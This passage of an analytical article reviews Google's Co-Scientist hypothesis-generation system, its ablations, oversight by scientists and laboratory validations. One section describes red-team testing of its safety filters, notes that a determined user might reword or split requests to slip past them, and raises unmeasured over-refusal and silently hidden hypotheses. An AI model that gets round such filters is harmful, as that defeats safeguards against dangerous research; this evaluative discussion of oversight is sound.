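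The overview mostly shows the ideas that won the tournament, although Gottweis and colleagues write that it effectively maps the boundary of current knowledge relevant to the goal. An area can be missing because the Generation agent never proposed it or because the Ranking agent ranked it too low, and a scientist reading the overview couldn't tell which.

The agent can also put the overview into a standard format, such as the Specific Aims page of a US National Institutes of Health grant application, which sets out what a project intends to achieve. It uses constrained decoding, which restricts the words a model can choose so that the output follows a required form. This could save a scientist an afternoon of rewriting, but it does not affect whether the aims are good, and a speculative idea may look more mature when laid out like a grant application.

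Finally, the overview can name researchers who might review the hypotheses, with a reason for each suggestion. The agent finds them through its literature review, so it will tend to suggest people who have published a lot in journals it can read. A postdoctoral researcher who spent two years on a failed experiment may be the most useful person to ask and the least likely to appear. (The example in the supplement omits the researcher's name.)

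### What the ablation measured

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether the Meta-review agent made reviews better at predicting which solutions were correct. They report the results as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Without the Meta-review agent | With it | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The authors' own dataset | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.076 |
| GPQA diamond | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.005 |

Without the Meta-review agent, reviews scored a correct solution above an incorrect one in about 52% of pairs from the paper's dataset, where chance would be 50%. With the agent, this rose to 59.7%, which is a real improvement if it holds up but still close to chance.

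An invented run shows roughly how much this would help. Suppose 20 of 100 hypotheses are correct, and the system keeps the 50 with the best review scores. If it picked at random, it would keep 10 correct ones on average. If the scores follow bell curves, it would keep between 10 and 11 using reviews with an AUC of 0.521, and about 12 with an AUC of 0.597.

The article doesn't give the size of this dataset or a margin of error. If the dataset held 200 solutions, half of them correct, and the two conditions made independent errors, the gain would be about 1.3 times its standard error, which is unconvincing. With 500 solutions, it would be about twice its standard error. Testing both conditions on the same solutions would probably make the comparison somewhat more precise.

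The gain on GPQA is 5 more correctly ordered pairs in every 1,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance. It also can't be added to the gain from literature search, because the two ablations evidently used different setups. The Reflection agent's AUC on GPQA was 0.643 even without search, higher than the 0.634 here.

Both tests also measure only how well reviews judge correctness. The article reports no test of whether the Generation agent writes better hypotheses when it has the critique. A fairly simple test would be to run the system on the same goals with and without the critique in that agent's prompts, and have experts rate the resulting hypotheses without knowing which ones were written with the critique.

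### What "recursive self-improvement" means here

The *Nature* paper credits Co-Scientist with "recursive self-improvement" in its results on test-time compute and again in its conclusion. In debates about AI safety, the phrase usually refers to an AI system that makes itself, or a successor, better at AI development, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Readers who know that meaning could easily think the paper claims much more than it does.

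Three different things could improve:

| What improves | How it would happen | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses in a run | The Evolution agent revises the leaders, and the tournament ranks the results | Rising Elo ratings and the Evolution agent's ablation |
| The prompts in a run | The system appends the critique | More accurate reviews on one dataset, and almost no change on GPQA |
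| The model itself | Training changes Gemini's weights | None, because the system doesn't attempt it |

The evidence is strongest for the hypotheses and thin for the prompts, although the hypotheses' Elo ratings come from the system's own comparisons. The article also doesn't describe any way for a critique to carry over to a new goal. As far as the article explains, a scientist who finished the ALS run and started one on leukaemia would begin with the original prompts.

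"Recursive" is fair in the programmer's sense, since the output of one round becomes the input of the next. For the process to be recursive in a stronger sense, better reviews would have to lead to better critiques, which lead to even better reviews. The ablation compares reviews with and without the Meta-review agent, so it can't show whether this happens. Researchers could test it by saving the critique after each round and reviewing the same set of solutions with each version. If the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.60 after one round and then stayed there, the critique would be a useful one-time correction. If the AUC kept rising, the paper's phrase would be easier to defend.

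Google Cloud similarly writes of a "self-improving loop of scientific reasoning", and Gottweis and colleagues write that the Meta-review agent uses its findings to "optimize other agents' performance" in later rounds. The agent writes advice, and the system passes it on whether or not the previous advice helped, but "optimize" suggests that the system moves towards a measured target.

Gottweis and colleagues mention reinforcement learning from human and experimental feedback as future work. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, so lessons from one run could affect others. Laboratory results would be a much better source of lessons than Gemini's own reviews.

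### How a mistaken critique could spread

A mistaken critique can affect every later hypothesis because several agents receive the same advice, while a mistaken review usually harms one hypothesis.

Suppose Gemini produces the false claim that motor neurons contain almost no Nup62, and 60% of the reviews of Nup62 hypotheses raise this as an objection. The Meta-review agent reports it as a recurring fault. In the next round, the Reflection agent checks for that fault, and 95% of the reviews mention it. The Ranking agent uses those reviews and picks other hypotheses, the Evolution agent works from the winners, and the Generation agent moves on to different proteins. When the Meta-review agent writes its next critique, the objection looks better supported, but the increase came from the previous critique, not from new evidence about motor neurons.

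Some parts of the design would limit the damage. The Generation agent uses the critique selectively, so it may still produce a few more Nup62 hypotheses. Earlier ones stay in the pool because the Evolution agent doesn't overwrite them, and a literature search might find a paper that measured Nup62 in motor neurons. These protections work better against a false statement of fact than against poor judgement. A search can't settle whether a hypothesis is "too speculative", and a critique that discouraged speculation could slowly push the whole run towards safe ideas.

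Co-Scientist's agents may judge research poorly. *NeuriCo* describes an open-source research system that carried out 180 runs on more than 60 machine learning ideas during a 20-week competition. Its agents synthesised literature well and reported null results honestly, but the paper concludes that they "cannot judge research quality". The finding may not fully apply to Co-Scientist, because NeuriCo's agents run experiments and Co-Scientist's don't. Still, if an agent's judgements of quality are unreliable, a summary of the most frequent ones will be too.

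One easy safeguard would be to withhold the critique from a random tenth of the reviews. If those reviews raised the Nup62 objection only 60% of the time while the others raised it 95% of the time, the difference would show how much of the apparent agreement came from the critique. The system could also require each item in the critique to cite a published source or be phrased as a question. A reviewer asked "Does this motor neuron hypothesis depend on a protein that the cells lack?" is more likely to check than one told "Nup62 hypotheses are implausible."

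## How scientists steer a run

A scientist can correct mistakes that Co-Scientist's agents would otherwise repeat to one another. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) call the system "scientist-in-the-loop" and write that they don't aim to automate science completely. The scientist sets the goal, may intervene during the run, and chooses which hypotheses to test.

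In a fully automated system, the machine makes all of these decisions. The preprint's example is The AI Scientist, whose agents define a research problem, run the experiments and write the paper. *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* (Shah, 2026) puts the cost of that whole process at about fifteen dollars. At the other extreme, an ordinary chatbot stops after each reply until the user writes again. Co-Scientist needs a person to start it, but its Supervisor agent then keeps scheduling work whether or not anyone is watching.

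A scientist who writes a goal, leaves for two days and then reads the results still counts as being in the loop. In one part of the leukaemia work, Gottweis and colleagues had the system propose drugs "without oversight", although people set the goal and picked the drugs to test. In the preprint, they also promise "continuous human expert oversight", which the design allows but doesn't require.

### Five ways to intervene

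| What the scientist does | What it affects first | What it can affect later |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the goal | The research plan configuration | All reviews and debates, through the criteria |
| Refines the goal | Presumably the configuration | New hypotheses, reviews and matches |
| Reviews a hypothesis | The evidence for judging that hypothesis | Its ranking and any revisions |
| Contributes a hypothesis | The tournament | Combinations with the system's own ideas |
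| Selects hypotheses to test | The laboratory's plans | A later run, if the scientist supplies the results |

Defining the goal has the widest effect, because every agent works from the resulting configuration. The goal can be short. For the antibiotic resistance study, the researchers supplied one page of background and two papers. The goal for the drug-repurposing study was more prescriptive and required the system to explain how each drug works, list the cancers it already treats, and discuss earlier research on repurposing it.

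A written goal wasn't enough to control the drug search. According to the preprint, the researchers also changed the Generation and Ranking agents' prompts to restrict the system to a fixed list of drugs and cancers. Someone who can only write a goal may find Co-Scientist harder to constrain than they would expect from the published drug results.

The scientist can refine the goal at any time, for example after reading the early hypotheses. A scientist who first asked for any cause of ALS might narrow the search to enzymes that a drug could block. The *Nature* article doesn't explain what then happens to the existing Elo ratings. If the system keeps them, a hypothesis that doesn't involve an enzyme could stay near the top because of matches it won under the old criteria. Starting a new run would avoid this but waste some of the earlier computation.

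Scientists can also write their own reviews, which the system uses to rank and improve hypotheses. These most likely affect the ranking by appearing among the reviews in the Ranking agent's prompt. The Evolution agent could also use them to revise hypotheses. Since the Ranking agent has instructions to ignore numerical scores, a scientist should explain what is wrong with a hypothesis instead of just giving it 2 out of 10.

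A scientist's hypothesis competes with the system's own, and the Evolution agent can combine it with them. Experts' best guesses gained Elo points when Co-Scientist refined them, though the ratings come from the system itself. New hypotheses start at an Elo rating of 1200, and the article mentions no exception for ones that people write. It also doesn't specify whether the Reflection agent can discard a scientist's idea in its initial review. Having an idea discarded would annoy the scientist, but letting every human idea through would waste computation on bad ones.

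Scientists make the final selection of hypotheses after the run, so it doesn't affect the agents. If an experiment on a chosen hypothesis fails, Co-Scientist won't have that result unless someone includes it in a new goal or in data that the system can search.

### Restricting the literature

A scientist can direct Co-Scientist to a smaller set of publications by referring to them in the goal. The system can then favour methods that use those papers to generate hypotheses. The scientist can also supply a private collection of papers and data.

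A scientist can ask Co-Scientist to favour a chosen set of sources, which is useful when the scientist trusts particular papers or has unpublished results. The system may still use other sources, and Gemini also retains what it learned in training, so a hypothesis may rest on a claim that appears nowhere in the chosen set.

Restricting the Reflection agent's search would be riskier than restricting the Generation agent's. If the Reflection agent, which reviews ideas, could read only 40 chosen papers, an idea published elsewhere might look new. The scientist would do better to generate ideas from the small collection and check their novelty against the wider literature. Gottweis and colleagues don't describe a separate setting for each agent, so the scientist may have to ask for this in the goal or do the novelty check by hand.

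### An example of rejecting a hypothesis

The following example is an illustration, not a record of a real run. The kinase K hypothesis leads an ALS run with a rating of 1380. The scientist reads it and writes this review:

*Impractical for us. The test needs motor neurons with an altered form of Nup62. Making them would take a year, and our funding ends in six months.*

The scientist also adds a rival hypothesis that ageing motor neurons lose phosphatase P, an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from Nup62. The laboratory already has suitable cells and a drug that blocks the enzyme.

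From the published design, the next steps would probably be these:

1. The system saves the review and gives the rival a rating of 1200.
2. The Reflection agent reviews the rival.
3. The Proximity agent finds that the two hypotheses are similar, since both involve phosphate groups on Nup62, which makes a match between them more likely.
4. The Ranking agent reads the scientist's objection during the match and picks the rival as more feasible.
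5. The Evolution agent writes a version of the kinase K hypothesis that the laboratory could test with its existing cells.

After one win, the rival would still trail the kinase K hypothesis, by about 1224 to 1356 under the standard Elo formula with a K-factor of 32. It would need five straight wins over the kinase K hypothesis to overtake it, if neither had other matches. Meanwhile, the Evolution agent could keep refining an idea that the scientist has already rejected.

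The *Nature* article doesn't specify how much weight a human review carries. The system might treat it as a veto, as one review among several, or as a comment that matters only if feasibility is among the criteria. The article also doesn't explain whether the objection would apply to other hypotheses that need the same cells. The Meta-review agent's critique might leave out a point that a scientist made only once.

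The six-month limit would have worked better in the goal, because the system would have stored it as a constraint and applied it to every hypothesis. The scientist can still add it by refining the goal. A review is better for objecting to one mechanism.

Giving the scientist a veto would make the system follow their instructions more closely, but it wouldn't always improve the science. The scientist knows when the funding ends, which Gemini can't work out from the literature. But they could be wrong about whether kinase K reaches the nuclear pore. On that question, the agents' debate might produce a more accurate answer if they weighed the scientist's objection against published evidence instead of just accepting it.

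### How much time the experts spent

For the leukaemia study, an expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the prompt that asked for new drug combinations. Reviewing the results and selecting candidates to test in the laboratory then took roughly three hours. Gottweis and colleagues report similar figures for the liver fibrosis and antibiotic resistance studies. Scientists who took part told them that the system does work that would otherwise take days or weeks.

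These figures cover setup and final review. They leave out laboratory work and the work of developing the system and adjusting its prompts. In the experiments on drug combinations, researchers exposed cells to each drug for 72 to 96 hours before measuring the effect, and they did every experiment three times. The exposure alone took much longer than the clinician's reading, though researchers don't have to watch the cells throughout.

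The saving is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of experts doing the same task without Co-Scientist. The resistance study is particularly unsuitable for estimating reviewing time because the researchers already knew the answer, and recognising a correct hypothesis is much quicker than deciding whether an unfamiliar one deserves months of work.

Three hours also leaves little time for checking. In one part of the leukaemia work, oncologists received 30 hypotheses. Three hours would allow six minutes for each, enough to dismiss the obviously unsuitable ones but not to check every citation. A careful scientist would probably skim most of the list and concentrate on a few.

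### What the system will refuse

The scientist controls the goal only within safety limits. The preprint describes three automated checks:

- The system reviews each research goal and rejects those it judges potentially unsafe.
- It reviews the hypotheses even when the goal is acceptable. It excludes unsafe ones from the tournament, stops developing them, and doesn't show them to the user.
- The Meta-review agent monitors the directions that the research is taking and alerts the user if one looks unsafe.

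Hypotheses need a separate check because a harmless goal can lead to a dangerous idea. For example, a request to explain how bacteria share resistance genes could produce a method for making a pathogen harder to treat. The alert helps a well-meaning scientist who hasn't noticed the danger, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

To test the check on goals, Gottweis and colleagues used leading language models to help assemble 1,200 adversarial goals across 40 topics, written to see whether the system would accept something it should reject. According to the preprint, the system passed every check. The researchers didn't publish the goals but offered them on request.

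The 1,200 goals weren't a random sample of harmful requests. If they had been, a perfect score would suggest a failure rate below about 0.25%, with 95% confidence. A determined person might try many wordings of one request or split it into parts that look harmless. The paper calls the analysis preliminary, which seems right. It also doesn't report how many legitimate goals the filter refused, which matters to microbiologists because their ordinary research can resemble dangerous research.

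By the May 2026 launch, Google DeepMind had added classifiers it built after its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations. They flag unethical goals and are meant to make the system less likely to reveal dangerous information. The announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifiers improved on the checks in the preprint.

If the system mistakenly refuses a goal, the scientist can see the refusal and rewrite the request. It is harder to notice when the system mistakenly excludes a hypothesis, because it hides the hypothesis from the scientist. The preprint states that every component, including the safety review, gives its reasons in a form that people can audit, but it doesn't specify whether the scientist running the search can read them.

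### Who can use it and what the logs record

The preprint offered access through a programme for trusted testers. In May 2026, Google began opening the Hypothesis Generation tool to individual researchers who register through Google Labs. *Gemini for Science*, by Kohli and Matias, describes the opening as gradual. According to the *Nature* paper, access depends on available computing resources and is expected to reach thousands of scientists eventually.

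Organisations use a separate version through Google Cloud. It was in private preview at launch, and its users included the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US national laboratories. Google planned to admit more organisations in the following months. As of December 2026, access still appears to be limited.

Google Cloud's usage logs are of little help in reconstructing how a scientist steered a run. They record the user, timing and token count of each successful run, but the documented fields don't include the goal, the scientist's reviews or the hypotheses the scientist added. The logs also omit runs that finished before the organisation turned logging on. According to the preprint, the system itself logs all activity for later auditing, but that record is separate from the usage logs an administrator sees.

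A laboratory that wants to explain later where an idea came from should keep its own notes. These could be as simple as dated copies of the goal, each comment, and the ranked list before and after that comment.

### Why keep a scientist in the loop

One reason scientists steer a run is that they notice things AI systems miss. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, gives an example involving Kosmos, the system that analyses data and searches literature. A Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. It at first ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region, and it needed the geneticist's correction to find a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells.

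In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science argues that AI models can learn only from human scientists, and that their lack of common sense can lead to unrealistic experiments. The invented example above illustrates the point about experiments, since the system proposed a test that the laboratory couldn't afford. The claim about learning is too strong. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, where checking an answer takes almost no effort, systems that generate and score many candidates have improved on decades-old results.

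Biology provides much less of this feedback, because each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik proposes a closed loop in which scientists still choose the experiments, while AI continuously reviews hypotheses against new results and records which hypothesis led to each result.

Arguments based on AI's current mistakes will weaken as models improve. A better model might have noticed the column in the DNA dataset, for example. The argument about choosing questions will last longer because it concerns what people want to know. The economist Ajay Agrawal, whom 张 quotes, considers asking questions the most valuable part of research now. Co-Scientist is built around scientists choosing the questions. A system could certainly propose questions too, but somebody would still have to decide which ones a laboratory should fund.

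Responsibility is a stronger reason, because it doesn't depend on the model's ability. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that such tools can't be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Scientists who use them must therefore oversee them carefully, disclose what the tools contributed, and answer questions about the work. Times Higher Education's *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable* takes the same position on authorship, and Google DeepMind makes Co-Scientist's users responsible for any decisions based on its output.

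Assigning responsibility doesn't give anyone the time or information to exercise it. The opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs* (2026) frames the problem as how people can remain "meaningfully engaged", not merely present. An engaged scientist would trace the top hypothesis's main claim to the original experiment, which may take all afternoon, rather than approve the hypothesis after six minutes.

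Gottweis and colleagues worry that systems like theirs could weaken critical thinking and make research more uniform. In the preprint, they link these risks to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions, and describe the evidence on AI and creativity as mixed. Neither version of the paper includes a measurement of how using Co-Scientist affects scientists' own reasoning. A ranked list encourages deference, particularly when every entry comes with citations and a finished experimental plan. Scientists could guard against this by writing down their own best hypothesis before they read the list, then adding it to the tournament.

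Scientists may not spend the time they save thinking about their questions, though Times Higher Education says research automation in general gives people more time to do so. The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system* describes pressure on scientists to choose safe projects that reliably yield papers, and argues that AI is exceptionally good at doing more of the same, faster. It cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69% of members of a large US scientific society said that the focus on quick results influenced the direction of research too much. Under that pressure, a laboratory that saves a week may just start another safe project.

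Wang (2026), in *AI agents are ‘aeroplanes for the mind’*, argues that the goal should be platforms that preserve creativity, responsibility and surprise, rather than complete automation. Co-Scientist has produced at least one surprise. According to 张, Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve condensates, which are clusters of molecules inside cells. The system instead proposed using chemistry to stick them together, which might stop the cell from reading a gene called MYC. The laboratory's researchers had never considered this idea, and they found it attractive in principle. If they had told the system at the start to propose only ways of dissolving condensates, they would probably never have seen it.

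## What the system and the scientists each did in the laboratory studies

In two of the three laboratory studies in *Nature*, on leukaemia and the liver, scientists picked from the system's proposals and then ran experiments. In the third, on bacterial gene transfer, researchers ran the experiments first, then compared the system's answer with a result they hadn't yet published.

| Study | Who set the question | What the system proposed | Who selected | Laboratory result |
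|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, single drugs | The research team | A ranked list of drugs | Oncologists chose 5 of the top 30 | 3 of 5 inhibited the cells |
| Leukaemia, no expert input during generation | The research team | Drugs without earlier evidence against this leukaemia | Experts chose 3 | 1 of 3 inhibited several cell lines |
| Leukaemia, combinations | A clinician | Sets of two or three drugs | Experts | 7 tested, with mixed results |
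| Liver fibrosis | Stanford researchers | Three targets and some experiments | Experts | Drugs against 2 of 3 targets worked |
| Gene transfer | Imperial College London researchers | A ranked list of mechanisms | The researchers assessed the top 5 | The top one matched their earlier finding |

### Choosing leukaemia drugs

Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is a fast-growing cancer in which immature blood cells crowd out healthy ones. Gottweis and colleagues wanted to find drugs for it that doctors already use for other diseases. They limited the wider search to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, had oncologists review the predictions, and then chose AML for the laboratory tests.

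Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked drug candidates for AML and picked five. They favoured drugs that act on several processes, especially inflammation, metabolism and cell growth, because these processes contribute to relapse and resistance to treatment. Binimetinib (a melanoma drug), pacritinib (a drug for a bone marrow disease) and cerivastatin (a cholesterol drug) inhibited the leukaemia cells. Pravastatin (another cholesterol drug) and dimethyl fumarate (a multiple sclerosis drug) did not.

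The ranking and the oncologists together deserve the credit for the three successes among the five drugs. To separate their contributions, the researchers could have tested five drugs drawn at random from the 30, and another five that oncologists had picked from the full list without seeing the ranking. They report neither comparison. Five drugs are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each drug had the same chance of working, three successes in five would be compatible with any chance from about 15% to 95%.

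The successes vary in how useful they are. Binimetinib had already been through a trial in AML patients, so its effect on AML cells was not very surprising. Cerivastatin's maker withdrew it in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle breakdown in some patients, so it lacks the good safety record that is usually the argument for repurposing an old drug.

### KIRA6 and the meaning of an IC50

For a harder test, Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence of working against it. This time the system worked without expert feedback and without scores from DepMap, a public database of the genes that cancer cells need to survive. Experts then picked nanvuranlat, leflunomide and KIRA6 from the system's ranked list.

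Only KIRA6 inhibited several of the cell lines. The researchers measured its strength by its IC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition. A lower IC50 means less of the drug is needed. For a cancer drug, the IC50 should be low in cancer cells and much higher in other cells, so that a dose can harm the cancer cells and mostly spare the others.

The table gives the published IC50s in nanomolar (nM), a unit of concentration. The last column is an illustrative estimate of how much a 50 nM dose would inhibit growth, assuming a simple curve on which a drug at concentration *c* inhibits growth by *c*/(*c* + IC50).

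| Cell line | IC50 (nM) | Control's IC50 divided by this one | Inhibition at 50 nM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KG-1a (AML) | 10 | 18 | 83% |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | 144 | 1.25 | 26% |
| TK6 (control, not AML) | 180 | 1 | 22% |
| HL-60 (AML) | 870 | 0.21 | 5% |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 1,750 | 0.10 | 3% |

The result for KG-1a is impressive because a dose that stops most of the growth in those cells would have little effect on the control cells. But NOMO-1 is barely more sensitive than the control, and the other two leukaemia lines are less sensitive than the control. On the same simple curve, a dose high enough to halve the growth of MOLM-13 would cut the growth of the control cells by 91%.

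Gottweis and colleagues report all of these values and suggest that blocking IRE1α, KIRA6's target, may work best against primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. That could be right, and it would matter because such cells are hard to eliminate. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and only one cell line showed the strong effect. Testing KIRA6 on several other primitive lines, or on cells from patients, would show whether the pattern holds.

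The control is also weak, because TK6 is only one cell line and descends from a different type of white blood cell. Healthy blood stem cells would be a better comparison, since a treatment aimed at stem-like leukaemia cells might harm them as well. The hypothesis requires KIRA6 to work by blocking IRE1α, but the growth measurements don't prove that it did. Researchers could check this by removing IRE1α from KG-1a cells and seeing whether the drug still had its effect.

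KIRA6 is also an experimental compound that no regulator has approved as a medicine, so developing it for AML would take much more safety testing than repurposing normally does.

The evidence against the other two drugs, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, is weaker than it looks. Gottweis and colleagues report that both had a limited effect on the MOLM-13 cell line, but KIRA6 had its weakest effect on that line and would also have looked like a poor candidate if judged by it alone.

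### Drug combinations

Doctors often treat leukaemia with several drugs at once, but no laboratory could test every possible combination. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three. A system that reads widely and suggests a few combinations would therefore be useful even if many of its suggestions failed.

The laboratory tested seven of Co-Scientist's drug combinations on MOLM-13 and KG-1a cells. The researchers were looking for synergy, a combined effect greater than expected from the drugs' separate effects. They calculated the expected effect in three ways.

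- The combination index compares doses. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the doses at which each drug alone produces a certain effect, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the doses that produce it together, the index is *d*₁/*D*₁ + *d*₂/*D*₂. Suppose the drugs need 100 nM and 40 nM alone but only 25 nM and 10 nM together. The index is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and any value below 1 counts as synergy.
- Bliss independence treats the drugs as acting separately. If one inhibits 40% of growth and the other 30%, the prediction is 0.4 + 0.3 − (0.4 × 0.3), or 58%. Synergy means exceeding that.
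- The highest single agent method only asks whether the combination beats the better drug, which here means exceeding 40%. It is the easiest of the three to satisfy.

In MOLM-13, the combinations were mostly synergistic. They included JNJ-64619178 with selinexor, and a three-drug combination of JQ1, olaparib and MSA2. In KG-1a, the researchers found both synergy and antagonism (drugs doing less together than predicted). They attribute the difference to the cells' genetics, since KG-1a has a mutation in TP53, a gene that normally helps stop damaged cells from dividing.

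KIRA6 therefore worked best in KG-1a and worst in MOLM-13, while the combinations worked better in MOLM-13 than in KG-1a. A claim that a drug or combination "works in AML" means little until researchers know which patients' cells behave like each line.

The success in MOLM-13 also lacks a baseline. Many of these drugs attack processes that dividing cells depend on, so some pairs chosen quickly by a competent oncologist would probably also be synergistic. As the paper says, Co-Scientist found combinations without large-scale screening, but testing a few combinations chosen by experts without the system would have shown how much it added.

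### Whether the experiments verified every hypothesis

Of the eight single drugs that Gottweis and colleagues tested against AML, four inhibited the cells. The drug combinations had mixed effects in one of two cell lines, and one of the three liver targets failed. These results contradict their statement, in the legend to the paper's overview figure, that "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified" through laboratory experiments.

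The sentence would be wrong even if "verified" meant "tested", because the oncologists selected only 5 of the 30 leukaemia candidates they received. The figure is misleading on its own, but the body of the paper is more accurate. It names the drugs that failed, calls the validation preliminary, and describes the cell experiments as a check on viability that can't replace preclinical and clinical studies.

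The paper's discussion of binimetinib shows that a result in cells is still far from a treatment. Co-Scientist had proposed the drug as a first treatment, whereas an earlier trial had disappointing results in heavily pretreated patients whose leukaemia had mutations in RAS genes. Gottweis and colleagues then gave the system a framework covering age, genetic risk, safety and drug metabolism, and asked it to analyse which patients might benefit. It identified frail, heavily pretreated patients, largely because the body breaks down binimetinib by a route that avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal drugs.

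The researchers present this as a success, and it makes a practical point about antifungals that a busy team might overlook. But the recommendation covers much the same kind of patient as the disappointing trial. Avoiding a drug interaction makes binimetinib easier to give but doesn't make it more effective. The recommendation may have been meant for patients without RAS mutations, or for binimetinib combined with another drug, and a clinician would have to clarify this before designing a trial.

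### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage from alcohol, viruses or fatty liver disease. It kills about a million people a year, and few treatments exist. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the study that Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford carried out with Google.

The scientists set a fairly narrow question. They asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells package and mark their DNA without changing its sequence. The system suggested blocking three proteins:

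- Histone deacetylases (HDACs) remove chemical tags from the proteins around which DNA winds, so the DNA packs more tightly and cells read fewer of its genes.
- DNMT1 attaches methyl groups to DNA, which can keep a gene switched off through many cell divisions.
- BRD4 binds to the tags that HDACs remove and helps cells read the nearby genes.

For comparison, Peltz reviewed the literature and chose two epigenomic targets himself. He picked EZH2 because drugs against it had reduced liver fibrosis in two kinds of mouse experiment, and SMARCA2/4 because it interacts with proteins that are active in scarred livers.

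The researchers grew organoids, tiny structures containing several of the liver's cell types, from human stem cells and tested drugs on them. They added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. They had engineered the collagen-producing cells to glow so that a camera could follow the scarring over several days, and they used a dye that marks cell nuclei to check whether the drug was killing cells.

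| Target | Who chose it | Drugs tested | Reduced fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | Yes, all three |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No, and it was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No |

Vorinostat is the most interesting of these because US regulators have already approved it for a cancer. It reduced the changes TGFβ caused in the cells' DNA packaging by 91%, and the organoids regained more of their working liver cells. The BRD4 drugs also appeared to help those cells recover, although one of the two measures of recovery showed no statistically significant increase.

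The table covers too few targets to show that Co-Scientist chose better than Peltz. If two of five targets work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the group of three 30% of the time. The study also tested three drugs against BRD4 but only one against each of Peltz's targets. A single failed drug doesn't rule out its target, since the drug may not have blocked the protein well enough. The comparison is still more informative than anything in the leukaemia work, because a scientist's choices went through the same experiment as the system's.

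The papers are less clear about who chose the individual drugs. Gottweis and colleagues credit Co-Scientist with identifying drugs as well as targets. Guan and colleagues say in one place that it recommended two of the drugs, but elsewhere say only that it suggested inhibitors of the three targets. Co-Scientist also suggested measuring gene activity in individual cells. The laboratory did this in more than 600,000 cells, though a group that studies organoids might well have done so without the suggestion.

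The researchers added the drugs together with TGFβ, so they tested whether the drugs prevent scarring. Most patients already have scars at diagnosis, so a follow-up study that added the drugs after fibrosis developed would better test what those patients need.

The objection that the drugs' effect on fibrosis had already been published has some merit. Researchers had reported by 2015 that JQ1 reduced liver fibrosis in mice, and laboratory work on HDAC inhibitors and the liver cells that produce scar tissue goes back to the 1990s. A system that searches the literature could have found both targets there, so the drugs' success in the organoids is weak evidence that it can generate new ideas. Guan and colleagues describe three other drugs in the study as previously characterised antifibrotics, which could lead a reader to infer wrongly that nobody had tested the epigenomic drugs against fibrosis.

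Earlier evidence in animals didn't settle what would happen in human tissue. EZH2 also had support from mice, but the drug against it failed in the organoids. Picking the targets that work in a better test is valuable even when none of them is new. However, this is prioritising known targets rather than discovering new ones, and with only five targets the study can't show that Co-Scientist does it better than Peltz.

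### A mechanism the researchers had already found

The study of bacterial gene transfer tested whether Co-Scientist could reach an answer that José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London already had.

They studied a family of mobile DNA segments called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head, or capsid, holds its DNA, and its tail injects the DNA into a cell. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria. According to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, cf-PICIs encode heads but no tails. The scientists wanted to explain how the same segments came to be in many different species.

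The Imperial group had started work on these elements in 2015. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) published the solution in *Cell* and called it "tail piracy". The heads attach to tails from phages that infect other species, and the resulting hybrid particles can deliver their DNA to those species. Before publication, the researchers gave Co-Scientist the question with a page of background and two papers. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to expand their host range.

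*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses matched the researchers' main finding. The researchers also assessed the other four, and write that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories. These new lines may turn out to be more valuable than the match, because there Co-Scientist could contribute something the group didn't already have.

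Several accounts overstate what the system did. Live Science's headline, *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, compares a decade of work that included the experiments establishing the mechanism with two days spent producing a hypothesis that would still have needed those experiments. Penadés and Costa did the experiments before the system generated its hypothesis, and they would have made the same discovery without Co-Scientist. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* nevertheless cites the case as "end-to-end discovery", in which the system generated a hypothesis that experiments then validated.

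A more serious objection is that one of the two papers, the group's own 2023 article, had already reported that these elements steal phage tails to spread. The system therefore only had to propose that the tails could come from phages of other species, which would explain the elements' wide range of hosts.

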